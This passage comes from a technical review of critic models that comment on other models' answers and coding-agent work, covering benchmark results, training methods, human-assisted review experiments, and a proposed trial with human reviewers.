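The gain was larger when the generator was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 21.6% to 30.4% with the Critique-RL critic. But it reached 29.8% with the fine-tuned critic, so reinforcement learning added little. Xi and colleagues don't report how well this generator does when it tries again without a critique, and the second attempt alone may explain much of the gain.

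Jin and colleagues used small critics with no special training. The generator answered a question, the critic commented and the generator revised its answer.

| Generator | Critic | Benchmark | First answer | After critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | GPQA-Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% |
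| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% |

On AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 40% of the problems by itself, but its comments seemed to help a model that solved 72%. The gain was only two problems out of 60, and the gain on GPQA-Diamond was also small. Only the gain on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, is too large to dismiss as chance.

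Most of the IFEval gain probably came from the chance to revise rather than from what the critiques said. The researchers picked out harmful critiques, which had led the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and reused them on its other answers. They counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The generator solved 77.8% of the tasks alone and 90.8% with ordinary critiques. With the harmful ones, it still solved 88.0%.

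The content of the critiques mattered more on GPQA-Diamond. By the same count, the generator solved 83.8% of the questions alone, 90.4% with ordinary critiques and 83.3% with harmful ones. A weak critic can therefore help on science questions, but harmful critiques can cancel the benefit. Achieving these figures in practice would also require someone to recognise the right answer among the 16.

Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the generator. They kept a critique if the revised answer was correct and the critique seemed relevant and useful. They used the generator with access to the critique to teach the same generator without access. On IFEval, this raised the generator's average accuracy from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On 121 GPQA questions held out from training, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The method is meant for tasks that weak supervisors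 can't judge, but filtering the critiques requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct.

### A small critic for coding agents

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that small critics can help larger models. The researchers trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise coding agents, which fix software problems by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the record of the agent's work and adds a comment that the agent sees before its next step, whereas earlier code critics such as CTRL's review a finished program.

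The critic checks for twelve kinds of error, including repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem and failing to verify a fix. For each error it finds, it gives one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. It then indicates whether the agent is on track and adds one or two sentences of general guidance. Each agent has 150 steps, and from step 100 the critic's instructions include a reminder that the agent will lose any work it doesn't submit.

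Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary model from Anthropic, wrote the training critiques. According to the Hugging Face model card for *Qwen3-8B-Critic-SFT*, Opus critiqued 500 attempts by CWM-32B and 483 by Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B at 500 problems from three Python projects. These produced 4,532 and 1,915 training examples respectively, or 6,447 in all. The researchers fine-tuned the critics to imitate the critiques and released the data and the 8-billion-parameter model.

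Gandhi and colleagues discarded malformed comments but, unlike AutoMathCritique, didn't check whether the advice had led to a successful fix. They reasoned that success depends more on the agent than on the critic. Without that check, any bad advice from Opus went into the training data.

#### Advice without code

The researchers told Opus never to write commands or code, propose a technical approach or say where in the code to look. They feared that a small critic giving detailed orders would replace the agent's judgement with something worse. For comparison, they also trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on detailed advice. With its help, Qwen3-32B solved 12.6% of the 500 test tasks and Qwen3-Next solved 24.6%. With the critic trained on general advice, they solved 13.8% and 25.2%, which is only six and three more tasks.

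The rule made a much larger difference when Opus itself was the critic, and in the opposite direction.

| Opus's advice | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 20.0% |
| General only | 26.8% | 38.2% |
| Detailed | 40.6% | 48.0% |

When Opus could give details, the agents often copied its code. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks, more than 30% of the lines in the submitted fix came straight from the critic. When Opus gave general advice, this happened once.

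This comparison comes close to the test missing from the research on repair rewards. When Opus gave general advice instead of detailed advice, 57% of the gain remained for Qwen3-32B and 65% for Qwen3-Next. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions for general advice also asked Opus to be brief and to intervene only when something was clearly wrong.

The trained critics didn't always follow the rule. In one published example, an agent was stuck on a failed import. The critic told it to read the source directly and gave the file and line of the suspected problem. The agent submitted a correct fix five steps later.

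#### The second stage of training

After fine-tuning, the small critics recognised errors much as Opus did but gave vaguer advice. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged a sample of 132 critiques and rated 67% of Opus's guidance as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. Of the student's guidance, 53% pointed in the right direction but was too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

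The second stage addressed this weakness. The 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten critiques at each checkpoint, and Opus picked the best and the worst for correctness and clarity. The researchers kept a pair only if the better critique was both correct and clear and the worse one fell short on at least one count. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

log σ(β × [log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))]).

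Here c is the chosen critique and r is the rejected one. A critique's probability is p under the critic being trained and p₀ under the critic from the first stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Training raises the probability of the chosen critique relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. The researchers lacked the computing power to train the 8-billion-parameter critic this way.

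#### Results for six agents

The table shows what share of the 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified each agent solved. Each critic was tested commenting every five steps and every ten, and the table gives the better result.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | 4B, first stage | 4B, both stages | 8B, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
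| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

Averaged over the six agents, the untrained critic raised the success rate from 15.5% to 17.4%, and the first stage of training raised it to 23.2%. Doubling the critic's size added another 1.8 points, while the second stage of training added 2.5 points with the smaller critic. Better training data therefore helped at least as much as a larger model. Each agent's best gain was between 5.6 and 16.0 points, and all six gains were statistically significant.

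The untrained critic made GPT-OSS-120B worse. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers tested with only two agents, followed the required format in 43.4% of its comments and invented commands in about a fifth of them. Nearly every error it reported was that the agent hadn't tested its work. After fine-tuning, 85.8% of its comments had the right format and none contained invented commands, so part of the benefit of training was teaching the model to follow its instructions.

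Some of the largest gains came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a fix in 36.0% of its attempts without a critic and in 83.4% with the 8-billion-parameter critic. The untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, which gave the same reminders near the end, produced about half of this agent's gain. GPT-OSS-20B had a similar problem and repeated the same command three times in a row in nearly all its attempts.

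But reminders to submit can't explain every gain. Without a critic, the agent based on o3-mini already submitted 99.4% of its attempts, yet its success rate rose from 19.0% to 29.4% with one. GPT-OSS-120B also nearly always submitted, and with a critic it edited a relevant file much more often. Qwen3-32B solved more tasks with a critic even though it submitted fewer fixes.

General advice helped one agent working on the Django web framework. The agent was using a text-editing command to add a method to a file, but the command matched several places, so every attempt left duplicates. The critic pointed out the repetition, attributed it to the choice of tool and recommended a different way of editing the file. The agent submitted a correct fix ten steps later. In another Django task, the critic intervened 13 times with much the same advice, and the agent stopped acting on it.

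#### Costs and limits

A helpful critic can lower the total cost of a task by shortening the agent's work. With the 8-billion-parameter critic, the average cost per task, including running the critic, fell from $0.08 to $0.03 for Qwen3-Next and from $0.07 to $0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B. With Opus as the critic, the two Qwen agents cost $0.17 to $0.27 per task, five to six times as much as with the small critic. These figures exclude training. Opus's comments cost roughly five cents each in the tests, so the 6,447 training examples probably cost a few hundred dollars.

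The critics had trained only on Python. On 300 problems in other programming languages, the 8-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate from 9.7% to 11.7% for Qwen3-Next and from 1.3% to 3.3% for Qwen3-32B, or six more solved problems for each agent. The paper's introduction reports larger gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points, but those figures match a different experiment on Python tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is also no longer a reliable test. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Comparing an agent with and without a critic removes some of this distortion, because the agent's earlier exposure to a problem affects both results. But a critic that had seen the official fix in training could still steer the agent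 towards it. The training tasks and the benchmark also shared at least one project, though no problems. A newer benchmark of unfamiliar projects would better measure how much such critics help.

### Are prompted reasoning models good enough?

Some results suggest that developers could skip critic training and ask a general reasoning model to find errors. In late 2024, ProcessBench found that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model with no training as a critic, located mathematical errors about as well as GPT-4o but less well than OpenAI's o1-mini. That comparison is now dated, but later studies found much the same pattern.

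Self-Play Critic beat a prompted DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size by only 2.5 points, and DeepCritic beat it by 3.7 on a different test. In Peng and colleagues' test of Lean translations, the best trained critic scored 87.0% and the prompted reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 86.4%, a difference of three translations. Even the untrained Qwen3-8B beat the trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 critic. For this task, starting from a newer reasoning model helped more than training an older model to criticise.

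RefCritic is the clearest evidence that critic training can still improve reasoning models. Its training improved one such model by 8.3 points on ProcessBench. Peng and colleagues' Qwen3 critics may have gained less because they already scored well on the test, or because they were trained on only 4,000 examples.

Prompted open models from 2026 also miss errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to flag nearly three in ten of the invalid proofs among the difficult ones in *AdvancedMathBench*, although it is far larger than the critics in this section. There are no published results on the same proofs for the small trained critics.

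For coding agents, prompting worked well only with a much stronger model. Opus, with no training as a critic, helped the two Qwen agents far more than any of the small trained critics did, at a higher price. The untrained Qwen3 critics hardly helped those agents. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, but the researchers switched this mode off when they trained and ran their 8-billion-parameter critic, according to the model card. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how an untrained Qwen3 critic performs with the mode on. Reasoning at length might close part of the gap without any training, though the extra text would make each comment slower and more expensive.

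## Do the critics help people, or only other models?

Critics can help people find errors, but the best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. No known published trial has had people review code or mathematics with help from an open-weight critic trained for the purpose, though a small one may exist. The open projects have instead measured repairs, verdicts and other models' ratings.

### Finding flaws in summaries

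Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques on people who were checking summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage, and a model trained on human critiques pointed out flaws. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when, according to the critique, it was set in a video game.

People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's critiques. This held for summaries written by models, by people, and by people trying to mislead the reader. The misleading summaries give the strongest evidence because the researchers knew which flaw each writer had hidden. Readers with critiques found the hidden flaw 50% more often, so the extra flaws they found weren't all trivial.

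Most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came directly from the critic, and there were about as many of these as unaided readers found in total. Assisted readers added only about half as many of their own, which suggests that the critiques partly replaced their searching.

Saunders and colleagues released their training data and samples from the experiments with readers, including the misleading summaries and their intended flaws. An outside group could use this material to test whether an open critic helps people, at least with summaries.

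### Contractors with a pre-filled critique

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues ran a similar experiment on code with natural errors. Contractors wrote critiques of ChatGPT's answers, some from scratch and some starting from a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. The second group mostly kept or deleted those comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing who had written them.

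| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Contractor with CriticGPT, against contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone, against contractor alone | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT alone, against ChatGPT alone | 62.7% |

Two different results round to 63%. The one in the paper's abstract compares CriticGPT with people. The other compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT, which shows the benefit of critic training but not how CriticGPT compares with human reviewers.

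Each percentage has a standard error of two to three points, so the difference between 60.4% and 62.8% could easily be chance. A contractor with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone in overall preference. The contractor helped by removing bad comments. Assisted critiques were more comprehensive than unaided ones and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than unaided ones. No setting of CriticGPT's search matched this combination of coverage and accuracy.

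The experiment measured the critiques people wrote, not the ratings they would have given ChatGPT's answers. A contractor could list more bugs and still misjudge which of two answers was better. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce better ratings, and that better ratings would train a better model. They considered it too expensive to test these assumptions by training models on ratings made with and without the critic's help.

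### A second look at "flawless" answers

OpenAI's check of "flawless" answers comes closer to measuring ratings. Reviewers with critiques marked down 24% of the answers they saw, while unaided second raters marked down 6%. However, the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged.

That selection could matter a lot. Suppose the critic flagged one answer in four, including every answer that an unaided rater would have marked down. Unaided raters would then also have marked down 24% of the flagged answers, and reading the critiques would have added nothing. The paper doesn't report what share of answers the critic flagged, so readers can't rule this out. A fairer test would have withheld the critique from half the people reviewing flagged answers.

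Even in that extreme case, the critic would have saved people work by showing them which answers to recheck. McAleese and colleagues found that when they prioritised answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer false alarms.

### No clear benefit on contest programs

In OpenAI's most direct test of human judgement, critiques raised contractors' accuracy slightly, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. The contractors saw two solutions to a programming contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and couldn't run any code.

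McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. ChatGPT rarely solved problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the researchers had to generate many attempts to find one that passed, while the critic wrote only one critique of each program and couldn't spot the remaining bugs. It was also an early version that didn't use the search, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better.

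Still, the contest test was in some ways harder and fairer than the one with pre-filled critiques. Every answer in the pre-filled test contained a known bug, so a critic that always complained would have had an advantage. In the contest test, complaints about both programs would not have helped anyone choose between them. The contest test also used hidden tests, rather than other raters, to determine the right answer. But contractors weren't allowed to run code, which made the critiques harder to use because they couldn't try an input that supposedly broke a program.

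### ChatGPT as a code reviewer's assistant

Studies of professional code review also give mixed results. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment with 29 developers. Some started from a review by ChatGPT, whose comments they could discard, rephrase or add to. These developers mostly looked at the places ChatGPT had pointed out and found no more high-severity problems than those working without it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, adding that the automated reviews led developers to more low-severity problems but didn't save time or increase their confidence.

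A model and a person can find different problems, so in principle they should do better together. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same changes, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. Much of this advantage is lost if the reviewer looks only at what the model flags.

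Developers may like such tools whether or not they catch more bugs. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two assistants at WirelessCar Sweden, one that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the one that reviewed first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference does not show how accurate either assistant was.

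### The closest test of an open model

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave people critiques from open-weight models that had no special training as critics. The 32 participants had university degrees, and most had worked full-time as data annotators. They answered multiple-choice questions from a Chinese school mathematics exam and an English exam. Some worked alone, some saw two solutions by a Qwen2.5 model, and some saw both the solutions and two critiques in which the model compared them.

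| Exam and model | People alone | With solutions | With solutions and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the solutions. In mathematics, the smaller model's critiques added the equivalent of two correct answers out of 64 and the larger model's added one, differences that could easily be chance. With the smaller model's critiques, people's average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5, which is a large increase given how little their accuracy improved.

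The models' critiques added little at this stage. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter model chose the right answer in 63.3% of its solutions and 61.7% of its critiques. A trained critic might have been more useful, and Wen, Lou and colleagues conclude that models need training in criticism.

### Fewer proofs for experts to read

A trained open-weight model could also help people by filtering out bad work before they see it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for mathematics. One model searches a solution, as a whole and in parts, for possible errors. A second model judges whether each reported error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The researchers trained this second model, a version of gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning.

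An expert then reads only the solutions that pass. For each valid solution that gets through, the expected number the expert has to read is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)),

where p is the share of all solutions that are valid, r the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects and f the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. On a set of research-level problems, with f limited to 5%, the trained system rejected 62.3% of invalid solutions. Having gpt-oss-120b judge each whole solution repeatedly and counting the votes rejected only 35.9%. If one solution in 20 were valid, an expert would read about 8.5 solutions for each valid one with the trained system, 14 with voting and 20 with no filter.

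Nie and colleagues calculated these savings from labelled solutions and didn't observe experts at work. They also used the test set to choose the cut-off for rejection, so the savings on new problems could be smaller. In separate case studies, the system found mistakes in 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and human experts confirmed them. This shows that experts can use such reports, but the case studies used closed models and had no comparison group.

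### What the open projects measured instead

Most open projects evaluate critics by counting successful repairs or correct verdicts. Others ask a language model to grade the critiques, but a model judge may have information that a human reviewer lacks. Yu and colleagues, for example, gave their model judge a reference answer when it compared critiques of mathematics. For code, they told the judge to focus on suggestions for improvement, which matter more to someone repairing a program than to someone deciding whether to accept it.

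*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had people grade critiques from open-weight models. The models checked the individual steps of AI agents doing customer service and data-science programming. Three annotators, each with over ten years' experience in data science, then judged every error the models reported. The table gives the results for the programming tasks.

| Model that wrote the critiques | Right place, sound reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
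|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 33 | 15 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 15 | 10 |

Overall, 52% of the critiques were right about both the location of the error and the reason, and 19% were false alarms. The other 29% gave the right location but the wrong reason, so they would have counted as successes if the researchers had checked only the location. The annotators didn't examine agents' work in which no model had reported an error, so the results don't measure how many errors the models missed.

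Checking reported errors took about 30 minutes per programming task. Pisupati and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that people need two hours to annotate an agent's work on software issues from SWE-bench. The difference is only weak evidence that critiques save time, because the tasks were different and nobody timed the same annotators with and without critiques.

### How well experts spot bad explanations

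*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides material for testing whether critics help people. It covers mathematics, science, medicine, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts wrote, checked or annotated the solutions, and most of the flawed ones come with a description of the error or its location. Recchia and colleagues measured the performance of experts and models separately, but didn't test whether models could help the experts.

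The programming part has 648 Python programs, about half with a bug that GPT-4 had planted and later failed to detect. For each program, GPT-4 wrote two arguments, much like critiques, one that the program was correct and one that it was incorrect. Programmers then judged both the programs and the arguments.

Experts' baseline accuracy in judging the programs was 98.4%, which leaves a critic almost no room to help. Experts had far more trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, where their descriptions of what was wrong matched the reference only 26.4% of the time. Some of these mismatches may be legitimate differences of opinion, since an argument can have several faults. But when Recchia and colleagues looked at common failures, they found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion.

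Critics that learn from verdicts or repairs can pick up false explanations of this kind, and a human reader may not catch them.

### Debate with a weaker model as judge

Some researchers use a weak language model to stand in for a person judging a stronger model's work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model solved programming and logic problems and argued for its answers. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as critic and either agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. None of the models was specially trained as a critic.

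The gains below are in F1 points, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
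| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims, though with only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate these two conditions from the models' general ability. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message made no measurable difference. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

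Their less technical account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each outcome. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic gave the correct minimum and a failing case, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

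In the other example, the critic correctly warned that a program failed for n = 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had separate code for this case and dismissed the warning with high confidence.

The same two conditions probably matter for people. They fit OpenAI's contest test, where the critic couldn't find the bugs and the contractors couldn't run code to check its claims. They may also explain why developers who followed ChatGPT's pointers didn't find a larger number of serious problems. But a weak model is a poor proxy for a tired or hurried reviewer, and Elasky and colleagues didn't test their explanation on people.

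### Can successful repairs stand in for help to a person?

A critic can earn the full repair reward without explaining what is wrong with the code. Suppose it is given ChatGPT's unsafe "/safedir" function and writes only "Use this version instead", followed by a correct function. The generator copies the code and the new program passes its tests, but a contractor who has to rate the original answer learns only that the critic rejected it.

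The new code is still of some use to the contractor, who can run both versions on the same paths and compare the results. The original would open a file in "/safedir_private", and the replacement would not. But the contractor has to think of trying such a path, which a good critique would have suggested. If the replacement is also faulty, the contractor has two programs to check instead of one.

Repair success is still worth using. A confident tone can sway people but not test results, and in Yu and colleagues' study, the critiques people preferred didn't reliably lead to better revisions. A critique that explains exactly where a program fails should help both a generator and a person. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, larger models wrote more helpful critiques and were better at using critiques to improve their own summaries, so the two abilities may develop together.

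In other cases, however, the critic's reward doesn't reflect how much its critique helps a person. A critic might correctly explain that a program's whole approach is too slow. A rater could reject the program for that reason, but the critic would get no reward if the generator couldn't find a faster method. A false alarm that the generator ignores doesn't lower the critic's reward, but a person may spend ten minutes investigating it.

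Critiques from Claude Opus helped coding agents more than half as much when they couldn't include code, which suggests that giving away the solution isn't the main reason critiques work. This may not be true of critics trained with a repair reward. Repair success is therefore a sensible way to choose which critics to test with people, but it can't replace those tests.

### A trial with human reviewers

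In a trial, programmers could accept or reject programs, and researchers could score their decisions with tests that neither the programmers nor the critic had seen. The programs should be natural attempts by current models at difficult problems, some correct and some not. The Python programs in *FindTheFlaws* would be too easy for experts. The programmers should be able to run code, as they can in ordinary work, and researchers would randomly assign each review to one of five conditions.

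| What the reviewer sees besides the program | What the condition would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How accurate people are without help |
| The trained critic's verdict only | Whether a bare warning is enough |
| The trained critic's full critique | The total benefit of the critic |
| The same critique with any replacement code removed | Whether the explanation helps without the solution |
| A critique from the same model before critic training | Whether the training made a difference |

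The results should give the share of wrong programs accepted separately from the share of correct ones rejected, since a critic could lower the first just by making people suspicious of everything. The students in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' 2024 study approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Reviewers who reject a program should also have to supply an input on which it fails. A computer can check that input, which would show whether they found a real fault or just trusted the critic.

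Detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% would take about 330 reviews per condition, or perhaps 400 to allow for differences between reviewers. Five conditions would then need 2,000 reviews. At 20 minutes each, these would take about 670 hours, or about 13 hours for each of 50 programmers. A university group could easily run a study of this size.

The researchers should also measure how accurate the critic's verdicts are without human reviewers. If they were as accurate as the decisions of people who had read the critiques, the reviewers would not be making the ratings more accurate. If people did better with the full critique but not with the version without code, repair training would have taught the critic to solve problems rather than explain errors.
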